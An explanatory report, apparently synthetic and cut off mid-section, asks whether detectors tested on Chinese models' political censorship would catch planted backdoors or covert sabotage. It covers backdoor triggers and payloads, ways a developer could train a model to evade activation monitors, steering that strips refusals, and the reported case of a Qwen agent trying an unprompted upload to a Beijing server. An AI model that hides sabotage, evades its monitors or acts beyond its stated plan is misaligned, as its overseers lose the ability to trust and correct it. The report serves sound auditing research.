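# What finding censorship in Chinese AI models shows about finding planted backdoors

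## Background: censored models, planted backdoors and detectors that read activations

Language models from Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot answer most questions much as American models do. On certain political topics, they refuse, change the subject or give false answers because their developers, who work under Chinese content rules, trained them to. This censorship is a real case of a developer training a behavior into a model that stays hidden until someone asks a relevant question. Many of these models are free to download, and safety researchers use their censorship to test tools for finding other kinds of hidden behavior, especially planted backdoors. A planted backdoor is a behavior that someone deliberately trains into a model and that appears only when a chosen signal is present.

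A tool that finds the censorship may not find the backdoor. This matters because American companies now run Chinese models in their products and have few ways to check what else the developers may have trained into them.

### Open weights, post-training and activations

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in a text and predicts what comes next, one word or piece of a word at a time. Its behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download, run and inspect the model, and it is called open-weight. The label "open source" is common but misleading. Hall points out in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the developers usually keep the training data and code to themselves. An outside auditor therefore has the whole model but cannot look up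 what the company trained it to do, or read the weights line by line like a program.

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, they adjust its weights until it is good at continuing an enormous body of text, and this is where it learns most of what it knows. In post-training, they adjust the weights further, using example conversations and scores for good and bad answers, so that the model behaves as an assistant with a certain manner and certain limits. Developers can censor a model at either stage. If they remove an event from the pretraining text, the model doesn't learn about it, and there is nothing hidden to find. But if they penalize answers about the event in post-training, the model may still contain the facts and not give them.

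To predict the next word, the model runs the input text through a long series of calculations arranged in layers. At each layer, every piece of the text has its own list of numbers, typically several thousand, called activations. Unlike the weights, which are fixed after training, activations change with every input and carry a lot of information about it, such as its language, topic and tone. Anyone who has the weights can record the activations while the model runs, but a customer who only sends questions to a company's server cannot. This is one reason so much of this research uses open-weight models.

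### Political censorship in Chinese models

China's government has long delegated internet censorship to private companies, which must police their own platforms or risk fines and closure. It extended this arrangement to AI with the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, PNAS Nexus, February 2026) describes the main provisions. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Article 17 requires providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before release. Providers must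 also ensure that their training data is lawful and prevent illegal content by screening and retraining their models. Article 21 applies the penalties in existing cybersecurity and data laws to violations.

These rules are enforced. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had completed the registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The regulator also audits models, paying close attention to how they respond to politically sensitive questions. That gives developers a reason to build the behavior into the weights as well as add a filter to the website, and anyone who downloads the weights gets that behavior too.

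The subjects include the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, Taiwan, named dissidents and local protests. To measure how models handle these subjects, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. Four models were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Ernie Bot from 2023, and DeepSeek from 2025) and five were American (two versions of Meta's Llama 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). They drew the questions from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. They generally asked each model each question in 100 separate conversations, and did this in both Chinese and English for every model except Ernie Bot, which they asked only in Chinese.

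The Chinese models refused much more often than the American ones. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between zero and 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

False answers are harder to measure than refusals. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it missed the key components of the correct one. For instance, an answer about Gao Yu had to mention that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. DeepSeek failed this test on about 22% of responses. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM failed on about 8%, within the 6% to 10% range of the non-Chinese models, and some of every model's errors surely come from lack of knowledge rather than censorship. The inaccuracy figures are therefore good evidence of censorship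 mainly for DeepSeek, whereas the refusal figures are good evidence for all four Chinese models.

The inaccurate answers were of three kinds. Some disputed the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one model replied that no official information in China identified him as such. Others were made up. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. The rest left out the point of the question. Asked about internet censorship, a model explained that the government manages the internet according to law, without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. This last reply is a slanted answer, one that repeats an approved account instead of refusing or informing. Users who get a slanted answer may well not realize that something is missing, as they would if the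 model refused.

Pan and Xu tested two explanations other than government pressure for the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models. The first was that Chinese-language training text is itself censored, in which case asking in English should have removed most of the gap. English narrowed the gap in refusals somewhat, but the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models. The second was that Chinese models are weaker or more cautious in general, in which case they should also have done badly on less sensitive political questions. On the 30 such questions in the set, the gap shrank a great deal. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was based on a version released before the 2023 rules took effect. This fits the regulatory explanation, although Pan and Xu note that the model's academic origins could also explain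 it. They do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

The questions date from June 2023 and the newest Chinese model in the comparison from 2025, so these percentages describe models that developers have since replaced. Pan and Xu also queried the models through APIs, the interfaces that let one program query another, and a provider can put a separate filter behind an API. A refusal in the data may therefore come from the filter rather than the model, and researchers would not find that filter by studying the model's weights or activations.

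The line between censored and uncensored topics is also blurry. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. Pan and Xu suggest this may be because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

### Planted backdoors and covert sabotage

A planted backdoor consists of a trigger, which is the feature of an input that activates the behavior, and a payload, which is what the model then does. Some triggers are semantic, which means they depend on the topic or meaning of the input. For example, the trigger could be any request about a certain country's power grid, however the user words it. Other triggers are arbitrary, such as a fixed string of characters that no one would type by accident. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor unless the testers happen to include the trigger. Scanning the downloaded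 files for malicious software would not find the backdoor, because it is in the model's weights.

Covert sabotage is a planted backdoor whose payload harms the user and passes for normal output or an honest mistake. Suppose a company uses a coding model to write software for many clients. The code is sound, except that when the client is a hospital in one particular country, the model adds a small weakness that lets an outsider read patient records. A reviewer who spots the weakness takes it for a common programming mistake and corrects it, so neither the reviewer nor the hospital has any reason to connect it with the model's developer.

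Political censorship nearly fits the literal definition of a planted backdoor, with a political topic as the trigger and a refusal or an officially approved account as the payload. People seldom call it a backdoor, because Chinese law openly requires the behavior and refusals are easy to see. But the similar structure makes censorship an attractive test case.

### Confirmed cases

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a planted backdoor in a model released by a major Chinese developer. In July, Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* described officials' fear of hidden backdoors as never established by solid evidence. According to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026), the technology publication Rest of World reported in August that no such backdoor was on the public record.

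The nearest thing to a counterexample is *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, which the Canadian AI company Cohere published in the autumn. Cohere was testing Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as an agent, able to run commands on a computer as well as write text, and had asked it to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, but then examined the machine and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no internet connection.

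Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reports that the behavior appeared in fewer than one in 100,000 actions across Cohere's tests, and that Cohere, which sells models that compete with Alibaba's, could not determine whether it was deliberate or left over from training. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026) reports that the model wrote a normal detection rule when Cohere ran the same prompt again from a clean start. It also cites researchers who think a training quirk is more likely than espionage.

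The security company Check Point then replayed the incident in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). It gave the model the recorded command up to the destination address and let it finish the command 64 times. The model produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid, according to Wes's *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026). A backdoor built to steal data would presumably need to send it somewhere its owner controls, so this result counts against the simplest version of the espionage theory. It does not settle the matter because, as Wes notes, the replays begin after the model has already started the command, so they cannot show how often or why it starts one unprompted. Wes concluded in mid-November that the evidence supported an unsafe action but not a proven backdoor. That seems right, since investigators have identified neither a trigger that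 reliably causes the behavior nor a consistent payload.

*Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) describes a Qwen model that wrote more vulnerable programs for a US organization than for a Chinese one. This difference alone does not prove that anyone planted it.

The lack of a confirmed case is less reassuring than it sounds, because a well-made backdoor would go unnoticed and governments may know of cases they have not published.

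### Probes and reference models

Researchers have built detectors for cases where a model's weights are available but its training history is not. In this report, a detector is any method that flags an input or a whole model as showing hidden conditional behavior. Many detectors use activations, the model's internal numbers, in the hope that they differ when a hidden behavior switches on, even if the output looks harmless.

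The simplest kind uses a probe. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model is producing a falsehood. The auditor collects a few hundred true statements and a few hundred false ones, runs them through the model, and records the activations at one chosen layer. Each statement is now a list of numbers, h, with a label attached. The probe is a second list of the same length, w, plus a single number b, and the score for a statement is

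s = w · h + b

The score s is the sum of each activation multiplied by its matching weight in w, plus b. A standard statistical procedure such as logistic regression picks the w and b that best separate the true statements from the false ones. The auditor can then score any new text and flag it if s is above some threshold. The method takes little compute because the model itself does not change and w holds only a few thousand numbers. Its main requirement is labeled examples. To train a probe directly on a hidden behavior, the auditor must already have examples of that behavior. Otherwise, the auditor has to train on something related, such as general truthfulness, and hope that the probe also detects the hidden behavior.

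A different approach compares the suspect with a reference model that the auditor assumes to be clean. The auditor feeds both models the same texts and looks for inputs on which they part ways. If the suspect is a modified copy of the reference, their activations line up number for number, and the auditor can subtract one list from the other. Models from different developers do not line up like this, because the thousandth number in one has no particular relation to the thousandth number in the other. The auditor then has to fit a translation first, for instance a matrix A that turns the reference model's activations into a good prediction of the suspect's on everyday text. What is left over for a given input x is

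r(x) = h_suspect(x) − A · h_reference(x)

If r(x) is small on recipes and tax questions but large on one narrow class of inputs, the auditor can investigate that class without anyone having labeled examples of the hidden behavior. This assumes that the reference model doesn't have the same backdoor. If it does, perhaps because one developer trained its model on the other's outputs, r(x) may be small even on inputs that trigger the backdoor. Harmless differences, such as one model having seen far more Chinese text, can also make r(x) large.

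Two numbers describe how well a detector works. Sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Suppose 50 inputs trigger a hidden behavior and 1,000 do not. A detector that flags 45 of the first group and 20 of the second has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%.

### Why auditors want a stand-in

An auditor can estimate a detector's false-alarm rate from harmless material, which is plentiful. Estimating its sensitivity requires real cases, and none are available for covert sabotage in released Chinese models. If a detector finds nothing in ten models, the models may all be clean, or the detector may not work.

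Demand for an answer is growing. According to Cohere, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in the year before March 2026. Hall reports that in August seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter were Chinese and open-weight. On November 20 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint investigation of American businesses' use of Chinese models. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the companies it covers include Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

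IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families, one of which it thinks would take six months to replace. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States. The committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of user data going straight to China, but it doesn't change any behavior already in the weights.

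So auditors test their detectors on a stand-in behavior. They can plant a backdoor in a model themselves, which gives them full knowledge of the trigger and the payload. But a behavior added in a short round of extra training may be unusually easy to find, whatever the quality of the detector. Partly for that reason, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) uses censored Chinese models instead. Developers trained the censorship into these models as part of making a commercial product, and an auditor can still check the models' answers against the historical record.

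## What a result on one behavior can show about another

Auditors can test a detector on a stand-in for the behavior it is meant to find. To score the detector, they must know which cases show the stand-in behavior and which do not. The stand-in must also resemble the target behavior in the ways that determine whether the detector works. Political censorship in Chinese models easily provides the known cases. But nobody can directly check how closely it resembles covert sabotage by a developer without examples of that sabotage, which auditors lack, so they have to argue for the resemblance.

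### Three claims about a detector

Suppose a detector flags censored answers from a Qwen model and rarely flags ordinary ones. This result supports three possible conclusions to very different degrees: that the detector works on a real hidden behavior, that it works on conditional behavior in general, and that it would find covert sabotage.

Finding censorship directly supports the claim that the detector works on a real behavior. This is useful because success on a planted behavior may only mean that the behavior was easy to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes conditions that a model with a planted behavior should meet before researchers rely on it as a test. Among other things, the model should show the behavior reliably when the trigger is present and otherwise stay about as capable as the model it came from. A censored commercial model meets the capability condition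 because it is the product itself. It meets the reliability condition less well, because Qwen models sometimes answer censored questions truthfully.

The claim about conditional behavior in general needs more evidence than this, because detectors can be surprisingly sensitive to how a behavior got into a model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret loyalty to a country. They trained four models on each behavior in different ways, using example conversations for some and invented documents describing the behavior for others. An AI agent then questioned each model and used various tools to try to identify its hidden behavior.

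On one group of document-trained models, tools that read or alter activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40% to 47%. On models trained with conversations to have the same 14 behaviors, these tools left it at about 34%. The most successful tool, which generated many openings for the model to continue as plain text, found the hidden behavior in over 80% of attempts on document-trained models but helped much less on conversation-trained ones. If a different training method can remove a tool's advantage, a different trigger, payload and motive might well remove it too.

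A detector could work on every conditional behavior that researchers try and still miss covert sabotage by a developer who had prepared for that detector.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have long dealt with a similar problem. A questionnaire may be intended to measure anxiety, but nobody can observe a person's anxiety directly to check the score. The standard treatment is *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure, and it matters most when no fully adequate outside measure exists.

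Their main example is an imaginary test whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The correlation is enough to support a claim about sweating, but someone who says the test measures proneness to anxiety has to address other explanations. The test might instead measure academic ambition, in which case a threat to the students' finances should give a different result. To find out, a researcher can derive several predictions from the anxiety explanation and check them. For instance, students with high scores should strike their friends as tense, and scores should have little to do with social class.

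Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A detector's score on censored models may be a sound result about censorship even if the inference from it to sabotage is unsound.

AI researchers often don't defend this kind of inference. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53% came with any evidence of construct validity.

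Cronbach and Meehl also argued that success on very different predictions counts for more than success on similar ones. By that standard, the best evidence for a general detector comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on about 160,000 conversations, each labeled by whether the model's last answer contained a knowing falsehood, usually one that contradicted something earlier in the conversation. They then tested the probes on three quite different problems: political falsehoods from Chinese models, AI agents doing a hidden task alongside their official one, and models trained to deny a hidden goal.

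They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. On political falsehoods, every type of probe reached at least 98% except on the smallest model. On hidden tasks, the best probe reached 98.7%. Results on hidden goals varied more, from 63% to 99.7% across eight models.

This supports a general detector much better than the censorship result alone would. It still does not extend to covert sabotage, because the hidden tasks came from instructions that the researchers had put in the agent's prompt. The researchers tested for these tasks by adding a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", supplying the answer "No", and reading the activations on that answer. A sabotaged model would have no such instructions in its prompt, so its "No" might not register as a falsehood.

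### Five premises

To get from "this detector passed on censorship" to "this detector would find covert sabotage", an auditor needs all of the following:

1. In the censorship test, the detector responded to the conditional behavior and not just to the political topic.
2. The auditor's prompts would reach a saboteur's trigger as they reach political topics.
3. Sabotage would leave the kind of internal difference that the detector responds to.
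4. The auditor could confirm a flagged case from the model's output.
5. The developer did nothing to escape detection.

Censorship by its nature satisfies the premises about prompts, confirmation and escape. The sensitive topics are public knowledge, so an auditor can write questions about them and check the answers. Since Chinese rules openly require the behavior and the regulator checks for it, developers have little reason to hide it from people who read activations. This makes censorship convenient to study, but it also means that a detector can succeed on censorship without being tested against an unknown trigger, a payload that looks like a mistake, or a developer who is trying to evade it.

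Even an accurate probe can miss a planted goal if an auditor tests the model without the trigger, as one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' own models shows. They trained it to steer questions about graphics chips toward a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs, and to deny that it had this goal. The model steered questions this way only when the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message, identified the user as an enterprise customer. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials made to enterprise customers, with a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 2% of the same denials made to users on the free tier. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without the trigger the model in some sense did not have the goal, so its denial was not a lie.

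Some methods may rely less on guessing the trigger. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly train the suspect model on blatant examples of a behavior, but let only a small random share of the trainable parameters change. They expect a model that already has the behavior hidden in it to pick it up more easily than one that has to learn it.

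Kane and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run computer code, but only on prompts that are hard to find. Training with 5% of the parameters free to change produced 64% as much of this behavior as unrestricted training did. The figure was zero for lashing out at the user and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that an extensive search had not found in the model. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger but does need a fairly good guess at the payload. They have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

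Sabotage is also harder to confirm. If a detector flags a request for hospital software and the auditor finds a security weakness in the code, the weakness may still be an ordinary bug. The auditor would have to show that it appears more often for hospitals than for other clients, and then rule out innocent reasons for the difference.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that their models became harder to audit after more effective training not to confess. That training targeted what the models said under questioning, but a saboteur could also train a model to evade detectors that read its activations.

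The nature of censorship doesn't settle the two remaining premises, so they need experiments. One is that the detector responded to more than the topic. This is hard to establish because questions about Tiananmen are political as well as censored, and a probe can pass by detecting only that they are political. Perfect scores are easy to get in this setting. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) got them from probes that only distinguished food from technology.

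The other is that sabotage would produce the right kind of internal difference. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, make the closest existing argument about this in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Their subject is strategic deception, in which an AI system misleads someone to bring about a particular result. Much of what researchers use to test deception detectors may be simpler. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably just carrying out a trained response, without aiming to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues point out that a detector could catch every case of strategic deception and miss a trained response like this one. A detector could also catch trained responses and miss strategic deception.

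A planted backdoor may be much more like the Alice model than like a scheming one. Censored models often still contain the facts they leave out, so a probe may be able to detect a conflict between those facts and the answer. A sabotaged coding model need not contain such a conflict, because its training may have made weak code its normal output for hospitals. Smith and colleagues raise a similar possibility for false answers, that training could lead a model to treat the trigger as changing which answer is correct.

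They argue that nobody can currently test whether detectors carry over from simple cases to serious ones, because serious cases with reliable labels are lacking. They do not predict that detectors will fail to carry over. Auditors looking for sabotage are in a slightly better position because they can plant harmful backdoors of their own, but they cannot test on a backdoor that a capable developer built to get past them.

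### What passing the test is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a pass on censorship should change an auditor's mind. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that a new detector would catch covert sabotage. Call a detector that would catch it good, and one that would not useless. Suppose also that 95% of good detectors pass a test on censored models, and that 80% of useless ones pass as well, because recognizing the political topic is usually enough. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the chance that a detector is good after it passes:

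(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.285 / 0.845 ≈ 0.34

If it fails, the chance is:

(0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.015 / 0.155 ≈ 0.10

So a pass raises the auditor's confidence from 30% to only 34%, while a failure cuts it to 10%. With these numbers, the test is a reasonable way to discard bad detectors but does little to identify good ones.

The test's main weakness is that 80% of useless detectors pass it. If a harder test let only 20% of them through and good detectors did as well as before, a pass would raise the auditor's confidence to 67%. Including political questions that the model answers freely could make the test harder, because a detector that merely recognizes politics would raise false alarms on them.

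The example also assumes that good detectors nearly always pass on censorship, which needs testing and could be false. If only 60% of good detectors passed, against 80% of useless ones, a pass would lower the auditor's confidence that the detector is good from 30% to 24%, and a failure would raise it to 46%. This is a realistic worry because the detector in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) responded strongly to all eight backdoored models tested and much more weakly to censorship.

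### What a clean scan is worth

When the auditor runs the detector on a model that a company wants to use, the detector may find nothing. How reassuring that result is depends on how often the detector catches sabotage when it is present.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% of models have a harmful backdoor, so that out of 10,000 models, 100 have one and 9,900 do not. The table compares two detectors, one that flags 90% of the backdoored models and one that flags 10%. Both wrongly flag 5% of the clean models.

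| | Sensitivity 90% | Sensitivity 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models that pass the scan | 10 | 90 |
| Clean models that pass the scan | 9,405 | 9,405 |
| Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan | about 0.1% | about 0.95% |
| Backdoored models flagged | 90 | 10 |
| Clean models flagged | 495 | 495 |
| Chance of a backdoor after a flag | about 15% | about 2% |

A clean scan from the sensitive detector cuts the chance of a backdoor to about a tenth of what it was, while one from the insensitive detector cuts it only from 1% to 0.95%, so the auditor learns almost nothing from it. The 0.95% is low almost entirely because the auditor assumed before running the scan that backdoors are rare, and the danger is that it could be mistaken for evidence from the scan that the model is safe.

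In the lower half of the table, 495 of the 585 flagged models are clean, even with the sensitive detector. A company that acts on the flags will mostly reject harmless models unless the auditor has another way to tell the clean models from the rest. It therefore matters whether auditors can confirm a flagged case from the model's output.

An auditor cannot substitute a detector's sensitivity to censorship for its sensitivity to sabotage in this calculation. A detector might flag 90% of censored answers but only 10% of sabotaged models, in which case the right-hand column applies. The censorship result can only change how likely the auditor thinks each column is to apply.

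With the numbers from both examples, that change is tiny. Suppose good detectors have 90% sensitivity to sabotage and useless ones have 10%. A clean scan then lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.70% if the auditor has never tried the detector on censorship, and to about 0.67% if the detector has already passed a test on censorship.

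## What detectors have found in censored models

The best argument for testing detectors on censorship is that no researcher designed it. A company that censors a commercial model has no reason to make the result convenient for researchers. Censored models also sometimes answer truthfully, which shows that not all of their false answers are due to ignorance.

Casademunt and colleagues chose censored Qwen models because they worry that a planted behavior may sit in one small part of a model, or may have little in common with whatever makes commercial models produce falsehoods. One of their results supports this concern. Earlier researchers had trained models to keep secrets, then extracted the secrets by writing the start of the user's next message and letting the model continue it. On Qwen3-32B, the same method lowered the average honesty score from 43 to 38 out of 100, so a ranking based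 on success with planted secrets would have placed it too high.

They propose the censored models as a test for methods that get a model to answer honestly and methods that detect false answers, but not for backdoor detectors.

### Catching false answers

To build the test, Casademunt and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 topics, including Tiananmen, Falun Gong, Tibet, COVID and the Great Leap Forward. They had Qwen3-32B answer each question five times and kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, using ten for tuning and 90 for the test. They scored a refusal halfway between a true answer and a false one, so the selection favored questions the model answered falsely over questions it always refused.

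They also needed true answers, so they had GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored American model, answer each question 20 times. They kept the facts that appeared in at least three of its answers and passed a check by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which left over 1,500 facts. A fact therefore counts as true if two American models agree on it, which is probably good enough for well-known events but less rigorous than a check by a historian.

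By default, Qwen3-32B's answers included 45% of the relevant facts, and 37% of the answers contradicted at least one fact. Answers from a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, included only 14% of the facts, and 45% of the answers contradicted at least one.

The simplest lie detector is the censored model itself. In self-classification, the researchers show the model one of its own answers as if another model had written it, and ask whether the answer is factually correct. In confession, they ask the model whether its last answer contained anything inaccurate or biased.

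They also trained probes on 306 pairs of examples unrelated to China. Both examples in a pair contain the same statement from the model, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, but the instruction before it asks for accurate information in one and false information in the other. The probe learns to tell the two apart from the model's activations on the statement. They also had GPT-4.1 mini classify the same answers, as an upper bound for all these methods.

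| Detector | Qwen3-32B: false answers flagged | Qwen3-32B: truthful answers flagged | Qwen3-VL-8B: false answers flagged | Qwen3-VL-8B: truthful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.8% | 6.1% | 99.1% | 6.5% |
| Self-classification | 80.9% | 8.3% | 95.5% | 29.0% |
| Confession | 77.6% | 27.0% | 20.5% | 51.6% |
| Probe | 85.7% | 43.0% | 68.7% | 3.2% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of false answers a detector flags and the share of truthful answers it passes. By this measure, self-classification scored 86.3% on Qwen3-32B, compared with 91.8% for the uncensored model. On the smaller model, the scores were 83.2% and 96.3%. These are strong results for a method that needs no training and no access to the weights. They also suggest that the censorship affects what the model writes about Tiananmen much more than how it judges a text about Tiananmen.

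The probes scored 71.3% and 82.7%, but there is reason to trust them less than these scores suggest. Casademunt and colleagues set the threshold so that a probe would flag only 1% of ordinary chat replies, yet the Qwen3-32B probe flagged 43% of truthful answers to the censored questions. Something other than falsehood seems to raise the score on these answers, and their political subject is an obvious candidate.

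The probes' training pairs were unrelated to censorship, but the researchers chose the layer and the wording of the instructions partly by how well each option worked on the ten tuning questions. Even with the best options, the AUC on those questions was about 55%, barely better than guessing. Scores on the 90 test questions were higher, perhaps because the researchers left out answers that were hard to label.

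### Getting the facts out

An auditor can also try to make the model answer truthfully. One of the most successful methods drops the chat format and gives the model an unfinished document in which a "censored Chinese AI" has just avoided a question and an "Unbiased AI" is about to answer it. The model continues the text and often supplies the facts. Another method puts 16 correctly answered general-knowledge questions before the sensitive one. A third trains the model briefly on honest answers about other subjects.

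On DeepSeek-R1-0528, a much larger model, the unfinished document raised the honesty score from 15 to 83, and the share of answers that contradicted a fact fell from 38% to 6%. On Qwen3.5-397B, that share fell from 44% to 14%. With honesty training, the small Qwen model produced 73% of the facts over ten attempts per question, up from 26%. The training examples did not mention the censored topics, so the model must already have contained those facts.

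No technique removed every falsehood. GPT-4.1 mini contradicted a fact in 4% of its own answers under the same scoring, so the 6% for DeepSeek is close to the best score to be expected. The lowest figure for Qwen3-32B was 17%, well above GPT-4.1 mini's rate.

Some of these methods may work by disrupting the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty. Filling the context with random chat also made Qwen3-32B more truthful, and so did training it on ordinary chat examples. Casademunt and colleagues acknowledge that the censorship may be weak and easy to bypass. If so, success here is little evidence that the methods would work on behavior a developer has trained more thoroughly.

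### Directions for refusal and skipped reasoning

Other researchers have looked for the censorship inside the model. A common approach is to find a direction, a list of numbers that separates the activations on prompts the model refuses from those on prompts it answers. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, began with requests for harmful help and ordinary harmless requests. They sampled the model's replies, searched them for stock phrases of refusal or compliance, and gave each prompt a score from −1 for full compliance to 1 for full refusal. They then averaged the activations in each group, giving clearer cases more weight, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction v. The position of a new prompt x along it is

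p(x) = (h(x) − h₀) · v

where h(x) is the activations on the last piece of the prompt and h₀ is their average over prompts with no clear score. A high p(x) predicts a refusal. This is nearly the same calculation as a probe's score, but researchers can also use v to change the model's behavior. If they add a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes, it refuses more, and if they subtract one, it refuses less. This is called steering, and it tests whether a direction affects the behavior or merely accompanies it.

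The method worked on all eight models Cyberey and Evans tried, which came from American and Chinese developers. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering cut the average probability of refusing a harmful request from 91% to 6%. Steering in the opposite direction made the model refuse nearly every harmless request. These results cover only safety refusals, not political ones.

Cyberey and Evans then tested three models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen models on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. These models normally write out their reasoning before answering, but they skipped it 60% to 75% of the time on 1,455 prompts about subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. They skipped it at most 5% of the time on harmful prompts and at most 3% on harmless ones.

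Checking for skipped reasoning detects more censorship than checking for refusals. The 7-billion-parameter model skipped its reasoning on 75% of the sensitive prompts but used a refusal phrase on only 32%. Many of the answers without a refusal phrase followed the government's position, so a search for such phrases would have missed them.

Cyberey and Evans computed a second direction from the model's probability of ending its reasoning immediately. Steering against it made the model reason again, and it then gave political suppression and government censorship as reasons why Tiananmen is a taboo subject in China. When they asked about Taiwan, the model answered under mild steering that the issue is complicated, and under stronger steering that Taiwan is an independent nation. The Taiwan result is a reason for caution, because Taiwan's status is disputed and an answer that changes with the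 strength of the steering may be partly a product of it.

Skipped reasoning is also an imperfect sign of censorship. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, checked 300 answers from a larger DeepSeek model, half of them refusals. The reasoning was missing from 96% of the refusals, but only 60% of the answers without reasoning were refusals. The other answers without reasoning included short replies to harmless questions and answers in line with official positions. When the researchers forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three, so skipping does little by itself to cause refusal.

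García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, tested whether political refusals are separate from safety refusals inside Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. They found that searching for stock phrases did not work on this model, because it often gives a slanted answer instead of refusing, so they had another language model judge the answers and count slanted and evasive ones as refusals. They computed the direction from 1,497 politically sensitive prompts and 3,712 others, including mathematics, programming and general conversation.

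Steering cut political refusals from 92% to 24% on a separate set of 340 prompts. The model still refused 99% of a standard set of harmful prompts, but its score on an engineering exam fell from 77% to 68%. In two models with 4 billion parameters, political refusals fell to about a third, but refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 99% to 55% in one and from 98% to 78% in the other. García-Ferrero and colleagues think that the large model, unlike the small ones, represents the two kinds of refusal separately.

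Even in the large model, the direction is not specific to China. Steering toward refusal also made the model decline questions about European politics and the British health service. The experiment measured refusals rather than accuracy, so the 24% figure does not show how many of the new answers were true.

### Features that only one model has

All of these experiments started from prompts already known to be sensitive. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, instead started by comparing Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on ordinary text. Llama was the reference model, but they looked for peculiarities in both.

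The researchers ran both models on the same mixture of web pages and chat conversations and recorded activations from a middle layer of each. The models divide text into pieces differently, so one may treat "1989" as a single piece while the other splits it into "198" and "9". To pair the activations, the researchers matched up the stretches of text and kept both models' activations at the end of each one, which gave them 100 million pairs.

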